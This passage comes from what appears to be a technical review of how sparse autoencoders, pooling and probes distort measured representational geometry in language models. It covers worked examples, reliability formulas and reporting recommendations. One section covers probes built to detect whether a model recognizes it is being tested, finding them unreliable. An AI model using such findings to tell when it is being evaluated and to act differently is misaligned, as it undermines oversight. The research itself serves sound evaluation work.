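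A tiny SAE shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE has four latents, whose directions point right, up, left and down. The encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each direction and keeps only the largest. These are the cosines for three pairs of activations:

| Pair | Activations | Codes | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.77, 0.63) and (0.63, 0.77) | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
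| (0.77, 0.63) and (0.77, −0.63) | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The first two activations are almost identical, but one activates the "right" latent and the other the "up" latent, so their codes share no active latents. In the second pair, both activate the "right" latent, and the SAE discards everything that distinguishes them. Codes can't be negative, so the cosine between two codes is never below 0. The opposite activations in the third pair therefore have a code cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated. The decoder restores the sign, but it can't correct the distortion in the first two pairs.

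With 64 active latents instead of one, crossing such a boundary changes only a small part of the code. But the reconstructions still contain errors, which matter most for similar inputs. Suppose an SAE explains 89% of the variance and its errors on different tokens are unrelated. The difference between two tokens' errors is then typically about a third as long as the distance between two random hidden states. If two hidden states are only a third as far apart as usual, this difference is about as large as the distance between them.

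A low overall error is also weak evidence that an SAE has preserved any particular feature. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error rewards an SAE for matching large displacements in activation space, not for keeping a given property readable. An SAE could explain 99% of the variance and still lose a feature that accounts for the other 1%.

Some studies compare dictionary directions instead. The cosines between these directions describe how latents relate to each other but contain no information about particular inputs, including which ones activate a latent. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small network with known features and matched each feature to the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active when their feature was present,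 compared with 17 in a poorly trained one, including some with a cosine of nearly 1. This is partly because some of the network's features point in exactly opposite directions. A latent for one of them appears to match the other perfectly when the sign is ignored, but it can't represent the other because its activation can't be negative.

A latent's direction also doesn't determine what the latent does later in the network. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) found that removing a single latent from reconstructed activations in Gemma-2-2B rarely shifted the output in the same direction across contexts.

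### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. If a latent's correct strength is $a$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is lowest at

$$z=\max(a-\lambda/2,\ 0).$$

The penalty subtracts a constant from the strength of each active latent, which can reorder the distances in an RDM. Suppose two texts activate the same latent with strengths 2 and 6, giving a squared distance of 16. Two other texts activate different latents, each with strength 3, giving a squared distance of 18. If the penalty subtracts 1 from each of these strengths, the first squared distance stays at 16 but the second falls to 8. Shrinking every strength by the same percentage would leave the relative distances unchanged.

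Bal measured shrinkage by keeping the set of active latents fixed and refitting their strengths to minimize reconstruction error. Strengths rose by 22.5% in the L1 SAE but changed by only 0.05% in the TopK SAE. TopK therefore avoids shrinkage, at least in this small network.

It does not avoid feature splitting or feature absorption. In splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and so on. With a single mathematics latent, an algebra text and a geometry text could have the same code, and both would differ from a cooking text. After splitting, the three texts activate different latents and their codes are equally far apart, so the codes no longer show that two of them are about mathematics.

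In absorption, a general latent stops responding in certain cases because a more specific latent has taken over its role. A latent for "starts with S" might be active for most such words but not for "short", which has its own latent. To see the effect on distances, suppose that each word activates one latent for its first letter and one for the word itself, all with strength 1 and with directions at right angles. Now let a single latent for "short" absorb the letter as well. Its direction lies halfway between the two it replaces, and its strength is $\sqrt2$. These are the squared distances between codes:

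| Pair | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| short–sunny | 2 | 4 |
| short–table | 4 | 4 |
| sunny–table | 4 | 4 |

The codes no longer show that "short" and "sunny" share a first letter. But the reconstructions are unchanged, so the distances between them are still 2, 4 and 4. Checking only the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

Jin and colleagues prove that both sparsity rules, L1 and TopK, favor absorption. In the example, the L1 penalty on "short" is proportional to 2 with separate latents and to 1.41 with the absorbing one. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent. We should therefore not expect a more thoroughly trained SAE to absorb less.

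### What happens to a circle

Many concepts vary continuously, and networks often arrange their values along curves, such as a loop for the days of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs represent such shapes.

Ideally, a small group of latents would span the space that contains the curve, and their strengths would vary smoothly along it. An SAE could also "tile" the curve, with each latent covering one stretch. Two latents can't reconstruct a loop around the origin, because codes are non-negative and adding positive multiples of two directions reaches only the wedge between them.

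Complete tiling would erase the order of the days. If seven days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, the squared distance is about 0.75 between Monday and Tuesday and 3.80 between Monday and Thursday. If each day instead activates only its own latent, with strength 1, both squared distances become 2.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analyzed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They found a mixture of the two solutions, which they call dilution. The SAEs used far more latents to reconstruct a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies, and each latent responded to a limited range of values that partly overlapped with the ranges of other latents. Neighboring values therefore share some latents, so the codes should preserve some of the order.

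To represent years, most SAEs learned latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, the latter active every ten years. If each code contained only one latent of each kind, 1990 would be as close to 2000 as to 1991, because it shares one latent with each. Its squared distance from 1989 would be twice as large, because the two years share neither latent. Real codes contain more latents, but the example shows how an SAE can reconstruct activations well while the distances between its codes are misleading.

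The researchers also plotted days and colors in several ways, using the three most relevant latents for each concept. Using the latents' strengths as coordinates gave a less faithful picture than projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by the three dictionary directions. The projection used the SAE only to define the subspace and took the distances from the activations themselves. Patterns of joint activity also showed which latents belonged to the same concept, but cosines between dictionary directions did not.

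Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, measured the change more directly. They took hidden states from GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements, and looked for clusters before and after encoding. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the cluster centers moved closer together overall. The researchers then rotated and rescaled one set of centers to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch (0 is a perfect fit) ranged from 0.15 for weekdays in Pythia to 0.63 for chemical elements in GPT-2.

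It is unclear how much of this change came from the SAEs. Before looking for clusters, the researchers reduced both sets of vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbors together but not to preserve distances. Two UMAP runs on the same hidden states would also differ somewhat, which would have been a useful baseline. Weekdays may have fitted best because they formed the fewest clusters, since a few points in 50 dimensions are easy to align.

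### Comparing networks through their codes

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* tests whether sparse codes make different networks look more alike. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE on each of 30 representations of captioned photographs from language, text-embedding and vision models. They then compared nearest neighbors among 1,000 inputs before and after encoding.

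With ten neighbors, the overlap between models was usually higher for the codes than for the original activations, especially between text and image models. With 100 neighbors, it was consistently lower for the codes. The researchers explain this with the Aristotelian hypothesis that networks agree only on local neighborhoods.

The fall could also be a property of sparse codes. The SAEs for text models had 16,384 latents, of which 32 were active for each input. If all latents were active equally often and independently, two random inputs would share $32^2/16384$, or about 0.06, latents on average. Only about 60 of the other 999 inputs would share any latent with a given input. The rest would have a cosine of 0 with it, so about 40 of its 100 nearest neighbors would be arbitrary choices among ties. Its 10 nearest neighbors would be much less likely to include ties. Real latents differ in how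 often they are active, which makes shared latents more common, so the ties are worth counting before drawing conclusions about global geometry.

Bangachev and colleagues also calculated CKA for the codes but declined to interpret it, arguing that non-negativity and sparsity both create a strong geometric bias. Non-negativity may be the smaller problem, because CKA subtracts the mean, which removes much of the similarity that non-negative codes automatically share. Sparsity raises the null baseline. In the same idealized case, the codes' participation ratio is about 16,384, so the formula from the section on sampling gives two unrelated sets of 1,000 codes a CKA of about 0.94. Debiased CKA would give them a score near 0, so it could still test for agreement between codes, though not between the underlying activations.

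### Would another SAE give the same answer?

SAEs trained from different random initial weights learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

The percentage depends on what counts as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, reports a loose and a strict measure. The loose measure counts a latent as shared if its dictionary direction has a cosine above 0.7 with at least one direction in the other SAE. The strict measure pairs latents one to one and requires both their encoder weights and their dictionary directions to match.

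Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a loose criterion like the first and trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. These are the results for several types of SAE with 16,384 latents (JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent):

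| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

L1 SAEs are the most repeatable, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately and suffer from shrinkage. More training doesn't eliminate instability in TopK SAEs, where about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In control SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although automatically generated descriptions of the latents could still score well.

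Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them hardly affects the reconstruction. They also tend to lie in the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost every time. They also recovered the plane, but divided it up differently in each run.

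Unrepeatable latents don't necessarily mean unrepeatable distances. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) analyzes activations that all lie along one line, $x=av$, as is nearly true of tokens with massive activations. One perfect SAE has latents pointing along $v$ and $-v$. Another uses two latents with the directions

$$d_{\pm}=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u,$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. If both have the strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and leave exactly $av$. (Two more latents, pointing the opposite way, handle negative $a$.) A third SAE could use a different direction in place of $u$. With $\cos\theta=0.1$, the active latents of the second and third SAEs have cosines of only 0.01 with each other. All three SAEs nevertheless produce the same code RDM apart from its overall scale. But it is not the RDM of the activations. The squared distance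 between $a=1$ and $a=-1$ is four times that between $a=1$ and $a=2$ in the activations, but only twice as large in all three sets of codes.

If we rotate the directions of the four-latent SAE by 45 degrees, it reconstructs activations spread evenly around a circle just as accurately. But the pair with a cosine of 0.98 now activates a single latent, so its code cosine rises from 0 to 1, while the second pair's code cosine falls from 1 to 0. The code cosines of two equally accurate SAEs can therefore rank the same pairs of inputs in opposite orders of similarity.

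These cases raise the question of what it means for latents in two SAEs to be the same. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between similar dictionary directions, similar patterns of activity and similar effects on the output. They prove that even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. For codes, the pattern of activity matters more, and they measure it as

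$$\rho_{jk}=\frac{\mathbb E[z_jz_k']}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\,\mathbb E[z_k'^2]}},$$

where $z_j$ and $z_k'$ are the strengths of a latent in each SAE on the same token.

Their method then matches whole dictionaries. Each latent has a weight proportional to its energy, $\mathbb E[z_j^2]$, which can be split among several latents in the other SAE. Each match has a penalty of $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, and the method finds the distribution with the lowest total penalty, with a small adjustment that favors spreading the weight. In two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, one latent in each responded most to the words "mom", "dad" and "my". The first passed 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight, so whether they are the same feature depends on which one we start from.

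In larger models, including GPT-2, weak latents caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Together they held only 10% of the total energy but accounted for 28% to 40% of the matching cost, while the strongest latents held half of the energy and accounted for 16% to 29%.

This suggests that code RDMs are more reproducible than lists of latents. The average squared distance between two random codes is twice the sum of the latents' variances, and the variance of a rarely active latent is almost equal to its energy. Latents with 10% of the energy should therefore contribute only about 10% of the average squared distance. They could matter more for distances between similar texts, which tend to share their strong latents. Correlating the code RDMs of two SAEs on the same texts would directly test how reproducible the RDMs are.

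### Averaging codes over tokens

To compare whole texts, researchers can average the sparse codes of each text's tokens. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average code gives exactly the average of the reconstructions. The encoder is nonlinear, so averaging activations before encoding can give a different code from averaging after encoding. In the four-latent SAE, a text with the activations $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ has an average activation of zero, which produces an empty code. Averaging the two codes instead gives 0.5 for both the "right" and "left" latents, which preserves opposite features that would otherwise cancel. Bangachev and colleagues averaged before encoding for their language models, so their codes describe pooled vectors rather than individual tokens.

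Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, studied what remains after averaging codes. If $\bar z_k$ is the average strength of latent $k$ over a sentence and $d_k$ is its direction, the pooled vector is

$$s=\sum_k\bar z_k\,d_k.$$

A latent with strength 1 on all 100 tokens of a text has the same average as a latent with strength 100 on one token and 0 on the rest. Averaging therefore removes the difference between a constant theme and a single striking word, which the token-level codes preserve.

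The researchers then divided the pooled vector's squared length, $\|s\|^2$, among the latents, with each latent contributing $\bar z_k\,(d_k\cdot s)$. In a small sentence-embedding model, a few latents dominated. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, while numbers and punctuation contributed little. The totals don't correct for frequency, which may partly explain the high contribution of nouns and verbs, but it can't explain the low contribution of punctuation, which is also common.

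Their dictionary differs from an ordinary SAE in ways that limit the comparison. It had only 64 latents for 384 units, so it compressed the activations instead of expanding them, and it was also trained to predict grammatical labels. The finding that its latents correspond to grammatical roles is therefore partly a result of that training.

Average codes have the same length problem as ordinary mean pooling. Code entries cannot be negative, so every latent that is sometimes active has a positive mean, and all texts share a common vector. Suppose each latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength 1 and independently of the others. The ratio $\rho$ from the section on averaging, which compares a token's noise with the shared vector, is then $(1-p)/p$. With 64 of 16,384 latents active, this is 255, so two unrelated texts have an expected cosine of about 0.28 if each has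 100 tokens and 0.80 if each has 1,000. If some latents are used more than others, the shared vector is larger relative to the noise and these cosines are higher still.

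## Can the distortions be modelled away?

Each distortion described so far has one of four remedies:

| Remedy | When it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | The researcher has the full activations | Compare all tokens instead of their average; use every unit |
| Correct by formula | The error depends on a few quantities that the data reveal | Small samples of texts or units; chance differences in wording |
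| Simulate the reading | Each hypothesis predicts a state for every token | An unknown pooling rule; effects of text length |
| Accept the loss | Different activations give the same measurement | Word order in an average of word-only states; whatever a sparse autoencoder (SAE) discards |

The first remedy to try is skipping the pooling, which researchers can usually do if they run the network themselves. The other remedies matter when someone else has already pooled the activations. Commercial embedding services, for example, usually return only one vector per text.

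### Comparing clouds of tokens

Researchers can avoid pooling by treating a text as a cloud of hidden states. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026) gives each of a text's $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$ and compares the resulting clouds by their Wasserstein distance. If both texts have $n$ tokens, this distance pairs them up in the cheapest possible way:

$$W_2^2=\min_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-y_{\pi(i)}\|^2,$$

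where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Unlike the Gaussian formula in the section on averaging, this version assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds.

It does not restore word order by itself. In the four-text example, $A=(u,v)$ and $B=(v,u)$ contain the same two states, so their distance is still zero. The paper notes that the vectors could also encode position. Suppose we add a coordinate that is 0 for the first token and $p$ for the second. Pairing equal words then gives a squared distance of $p^2$ per token, and pairing equal positions gives 2, so the squared distance between $A$ and $B$ is the smaller of the two. The analyst's choice of $p$ therefore determines how much word order affects the distance.

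Comparisons between clouds are also noisy in high dimensions. In the noise model from the section on averaging, with 4,096 units and $\sigma=1$, the averages of two unrelated 100-token texts from the same distribution have a squared distance of about 82. The squared Wasserstein distance between their clouds is nearly 8,000, because even the best-matched tokens have mostly unrelated noise. A topic difference with a squared length of 100 would more than double the squared distance between the averages but add only about 1% to the squared Wasserstein distance. Real texts share words and contexts, which should reduce the noise's contribution to the Wasserstein distance.

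The evidence for keeping the whole cloud is mixed. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a faster relative of the Wasserstein distance, corrupted texts by inserting a special marker token. A standard score for comparing collections of texts, computed from averaged states, was already near its minimum when the markers reached 10%, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe corruption. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) compares stretches of a model's reasoning by Wasserstein distance because the clouds of correct and incorrect solutions differ in shape as well as in average. But Hara and colleagues point out that modern encoders with mean pooling perform about as well as methods that compare token lists, and need less computation.

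### Correcting for the choice of wording

The section on sampling gave formulas that correct for small numbers of texts and units, and a similar formula can correct for the choice of wording. When researchers compare a vision model with a language model, the vision model receives a photograph, but the language model receives only one person's description of it. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats the differences between descriptions as measurement noise.

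Write the state for one caption as $\mu(s)+\varepsilon$, where $\mu(s)$ is the average state over all captions that people might write for scene $s$. Let $B$ be the covariance of $\mu(s)$ across scenes and $W$ the average covariance of $\varepsilon$. If the noise differs independently from caption to caption and is unrelated to noise on the image side, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\,A_x\,A_y,\qquad A(r)=\frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B+W/r\|_F}.$$

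$\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the score that averaging infinitely many observations per scene would give. The reliability factor $A(r)$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that score remains with $r$ observations per scene. Two captions per scene are enough to estimate $A(r)$, because their noise is uncorrelated and so the covariance between them is $B$.

Psychologists have long used a simpler correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, which assumes that $W$ is proportional to $B$. Kutlu proves that the formula underestimates the benefit of averaging when this assumption fails. If $A(1)=0.5$, the formula gives 0.83 for five captions, but the correct value is 0.94 if all the noise lies in directions in which scenes don't differ.

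Kutlu compared the vision model DINOv2 with 16 language models on 5,000 video clips, each with 20 captions. Two captions per clip were enough to predict the scores for averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. With one caption per clip, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored higher than all the 7-billion-parameter language models, but after the correction it scored below the Pythia language models. Its advantage had come from representing different captions of the same clip more consistently.

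The formula removes only errors that vary between captions. If every caption ignores the background, or the pooling rule always discards word order, the error becomes part of $\mu(s)$. Averaging more captions then makes the estimated geometry more precise but does not remove this error.

### The brain-imaging method on a language model

For errors that no formula covers, an analyst could follow Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen and simulate the measurement for each hypothesis. On a language model, the procedure would go roughly like this:

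1. State each hypothesis as a hidden state for every token of every text. One hypothesis might be that a state reflects only the current word, another that it reflects all words so far. The states of a second network can also serve as a hypothesis.
2. Process these hypothetical states exactly as the study processed the real ones, with the same tokenizer, excluded tokens, pooling rule and sparse encoder.
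3. List everything unknown, such as the number of tokens averaged, and give each possible value a prior probability.
4. Compute the RDM that each hypothesis predicts for each combination of values.
5. Calculate how likely the observed RDM is under each prediction, average over the unknown values, and apply Bayes' rule, as in probabilistic RSA.
6. Check the result on texts that played no part in any fitting.

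For mean pooling, a hypothesis doesn't have to describe individual units. Let $K$ be a table of inner products between tokens, and let $\overline{K}_{ab}$ be its average over all pairs with one token from text $a$ and one from text $b$. The squared distance between the pooled vectors is

$$\overline{K}_{aa}+\overline{K}_{bb}-2\,\overline{K}_{ab}.$$

We therefore need to specify only how similar the tokens are to each other, whereas a voxel simulation also needs a position for every unit.

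Sparse codes make the second step harder. An SAE trained on Llama's activations can't encode hypothetical states that use different coordinates. The analyst would have to train new SAEs on those states with the same settings, using several random starts because SAEs differ from run to run.

The fifth step needs an estimate of how much an observed RDM can differ from a correct prediction. Brain researchers estimate this from repeated scans, but a network produces the same activations every time it is given the same input. The differences come instead from what the hypotheses leave out. Rewording each text, as in Kutlu's captions, would give at least a rough idea of how large these differences are.

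For the sixth step, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides a cross-validation method with public software. Texts could replace the images, and copies of a network trained from different random initializations could replace the subjects.

### A worked case with an unknown window

Suppose a paper reports an RDM based on an average over the last tokens of each text but doesn't say how many tokens. Each text has four words, and a word counts as 1 if it is about sport and 0 otherwise. "Early" has three sport words followed by one non-sport word, "Late" has a single sport word at the end, and "None" has no sport words.

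Under the word hypothesis, each token's state is just the number for its own word. Under the context hypothesis, it is the average of the numbers up to that point. The table shows how the total squared distance divides among the three pairs, in percent:

| Hypothesis and reading | Early–Late | Early–None | Late–None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, tokens kept apart | 50 | 38 | 13 |
| Context, tokens kept apart | 47 | 52 | 1 |
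| Word, last token | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Word, last two averaged | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Word, all four averaged | 29 | 64 | 7 |
| Context, last token | 29 | 64 | 7 |
| Context, last two averaged | 42 | 57 | 1 |
| Context, all four averaged | 46 | 53 | 0 |

Suppose the published RDM has shares of 5, 50 and 45. Ordinary RSA compares it with the two RDMs that keep the tokens separate. The Spearman correlation is −0.5 for the word hypothesis and +0.5 for the context hypothesis, so the context hypothesis fits better.

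To simulate the reading, give windows of one, two and four tokens a prior probability of one third each. Let the likelihood of each prediction be proportional to

$$e^{-E/(2\cdot 0.2^2)},$$

where $E$ is the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed shares, written as fractions. The average likelihood over the three windows is 0.336 for the word hypothesis and 0.030 for the context hypothesis. If both were equally plausible beforehand, the word hypothesis now has a probability of 92%. The error width of 0.2 is a guess, and with 0.1 the probability would exceed 99.99%.

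Suppose the published shares are 29, 64 and 7. Ordinary RSA gives the context hypothesis a correlation of 1 and the word hypothesis 0.5. But two settings match the data exactly: a network with word-only states whose analyst averaged all four tokens, and a network that does the averaging itself and whose analyst read the last token. The simulation gives the context hypothesis only 69%, and this falls toward 50% as the assumed error shrinks to zero. More precise data wouldn't help readers tell these settings apart, but they could do so if the paper stated the window.

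### Hypotheses that no statistics can separate

Other ties remain even when the analyst knows the pooling rule exactly. Return to the texts $A=(u,v)$ and $B=(v,u)$. Under one hypothesis, each token keeps its own state, and the squared distance between the texts is 4. Under another, both tokens in both texts have the state $(0.5,0.5)$, and the distance is 0. The average is $(0.5,0.5)$ in every case. If the hypotheses agree about the other two texts, they predict the same averaged RDM, $d$, so they also have the same likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives

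$$\frac{p(H_1\mid d)}{p(H_2\mid d)}=\frac{p(H_1)}{p(H_2)},$$

which means that the data leave the odds where they were. This happens with any linear reading $M$ if the hypotheses differ only in the null space of $M$. A different reading can separate them. The last token alone gives a squared distance of 2 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second.

Exact ties of this kind may be rare in real networks. *SOL* cites a 2026 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that the mapping from a text to its last hidden state is almost surely invertible, so two different texts should almost never share a last state. But an invertible mapping can still shrink some differences so much that no practical probe detects them. The distances between states may then reveal little about the texts, even if each text can in principle be recovered from its state.

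RDMs can also differ between networks that compute the same function. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that if the inputs have symmetries, functionally equivalent networks can have very different geometries, from codes that separate every factor to codes that mix them all. Some forms of training make a network's code drift among these options, which changes its similarity matrix. Even a perfect measurement model would therefore recover only the geometry a network happens to have, which its task may not require.

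### What is unknown in each field

Brain imaging researchers have detailed hypotheses, such as the layers of AlexNet, but an uncertain measurement. By contrast, researchers who study language models usually know the measurement exactly, can repeat it without noise, and can replace any state to see how the output changes. But they have no agreed list of features from which to build a hypothesis, and hypotheses about topic or grammar leave most of a hidden state unexplained.

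Causal representation learning studies when data determine such hidden factors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that researchers in this field assume a true set of factors behind the observations, then ask whether they can recover it from the observations alone or need extra information, such as paired samples or data from several environments. Interpretability research often starts without such a set, since "feature" can mean a single neuron in one study and part of a circuit in another.

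Explicit measurement models for networks are still uncommon. Besides Kutlu's, the closest example concerns interventions. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes the results of a set of interventions as

$$\tilde y=Ax+w.$$

Each row of $A$ records which components an intervention changed and by how much. The unknown $x$ contains each component's effect on the output, and $w$ contains whatever the linear prediction misses. A large intervention increases $w$ because the network responds nonlinearly, while a very small one magnifies measurement errors when the analyst divides by its size.

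Erramilli starts with the estimate that takes the least computation, tests it on new interventions, and adds complexity only if the errors require it. In one experiment, effects estimated from gradients explained 81.8% of the variance in new interventions, and multiplying them all by a single fitted number raised this to 96.0%. For refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, adding up the separate effects of components explained 98.3%, and including pairs of components brought no detectable improvement. But the estimate for GPT-2 needed a term for the interaction between two groups of attention heads.

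None of this work tests whether a known token-level geometry can be recovered after pooling, which is the kind of test Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen ran with AlexNet. A version for language models would need few resources. One researcher could take the hidden states of five layers of Llama-3.1-8B for a few hundred texts, choose a layer, a pooling window and a rule for excluding tokens, and share only the resulting RDM. A second researcher would then try to identify the layer, once with a simulation of the measurement process and once without.

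The layers of a single network may be too similar for a demanding test, so the first researcher could also plant a geometry, for example by adding to each state a component that arranges topics in a circle. Two controls would show whether the method avoids unsupported conclusions. It should assign equal probability to two candidates that differ only in a way that averaging erases. It should also reject all the candidates if the true geometry isn't among them, which probabilistic RSA could not do.

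### Probes as measuring instruments

Probes need similar tests. Psychologists check whether an instrument is reliable (repeated measurements agree) and valid (it measures what it is supposed to).

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracting the average over prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the prompts.

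Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. When Noël also varied choices that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to search and whether to drop the start marker before pooling, these accounted for 27.5%. The reliability of a comparison between models with $k$ prompt combinations and $n$ sets of test items is

$$\frac{V}{V+\dfrac{P}{k}+\dfrac{T}{n}+\dfrac{R}{kn}}.$$

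Here $V$ is the variance between models, $P$ and $T$ describe how much the models' relative scores change with the prompts and with the test items, and $R$ is the remaining variance. With one prompt combination and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Reaching the conventional 0.80 would take about nine prompt combinations if the true differences between the models are as large as those in published scores. These estimates come from four models. In two other model families the numbers changed, but differences between models still accounted for a small share of the variance.

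The validity of the probe scores was also doubtful. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes of test items with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could score well by detecting the format of a question. When Noël shuffled the labels used to build one earlier study's probes, the meaningless probes still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

A failed probe can be just as misleading. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for moral content at the token just before a model's reply. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, directions that represent moral content had an overlap of 0.40 to 0.47 with the subspace meant to capture it, while the top 5% of random directions exceeded 0.557. Because these positive controls, which should have scored high, fell below that threshold, a low score for some other direction can't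 show that moral content is absent. The participation ratio was 14.7 at that token, compared with at least 40 at the tokens of the request, so random directions overlapped with almost any subspace.

Massive activations caused a similar failure in Qwen2.5-7B. A single unit held 59% of the variance, so nearly all random directions looked alike. Rescaling every unit to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 and made the test usable again.

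*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) lists what a study should report before its reading of a network's neurons counts as a measurement: the population of prompts, the unit, evidence that the numbers come from the model, and, when comparing training checkpoints, the smallest detectable change. Wilam generated two independent sets of prompts for 188 elements of the Python language and measured how strongly each neuron of a code model responded to each element. The two sets gave nearly identical results, with a median cosine of 0.986. But changing the mix of surrounding code shifted the results 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts did, so the high reliability held only for one particular population of prompts.

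To test validity, Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to each element. At positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token, this raised the fully pretrained model's prediction error by a median of 0.40 nats more than switching off the same number of random neurons. Almost all linear probes were nearly 100% accurate, so they could not have ranked the elements this way.

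A repeatable result can still be an artifact of the measuring instrument. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) describes a phase transition, measured to three decimal places, that came entirely from how the probe was built. The same probe also detected a real change during a model's training. Telling the two apart required varying the probe's construction with the model fixed, and varying the model with the probe fixed.

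### Should a corrected geometry predict behavior?

The layers after a hidden state also take a reading of it. If a small change $\delta$ in the state changes the output by approximately $J\delta$, the squared change in the output is

$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\delta,$$

which has the same form as a distance measured through $M$. Differences that $J$ maps to zero have no immediate effect on the output, however large they are. We should therefore expect a corrected geometry to predict behavior only after accounting for what later layers read.

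Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances in Llama-3.1-8B's activations with distances between its output probabilities. They asked questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a curve through these averages. Distances along the curve tracked the outputs better than straight-line distances did:

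| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because distances along any two curves will correlate almost perfectly if both curves pass through the ages in the same order with roughly even spacing. The activations also came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output.

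The interventions are stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's state with points along a path from one answer to another. The most likely answer moved through the days in order when the path followed the curve, but jumped between nonadjacent days when the path was straight. On the straight path, unrelated words also sometimes became more likely than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that steering along a fitted curve kept a model's outputs closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did.

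An intervention can therefore show whether a geometry is useful for changing a model's behavior. It is less suitable for testing what information the activations contain, because a monitor may need to detect something that hasn't affected the output yet.

### What a study should report

Most of these problems are easier to find, and some only possible to fix, if a study reports the following:

- **Target:** which geometry the study is trying to measure, such as that of token sequences, pooled vectors or features.
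- **Texts:** how the researchers chose them, how many there are, the distribution of their lengths in tokens, and the exact wording of any prompts.
- **Reading:** the layer, the token positions, the excluded tokens, the pooling rule, and any centering or rescaling, preferably with the code.
- **Sampling:** the number of units, the participation ratio, the number of layers searched, and the score for shuffled inputs.
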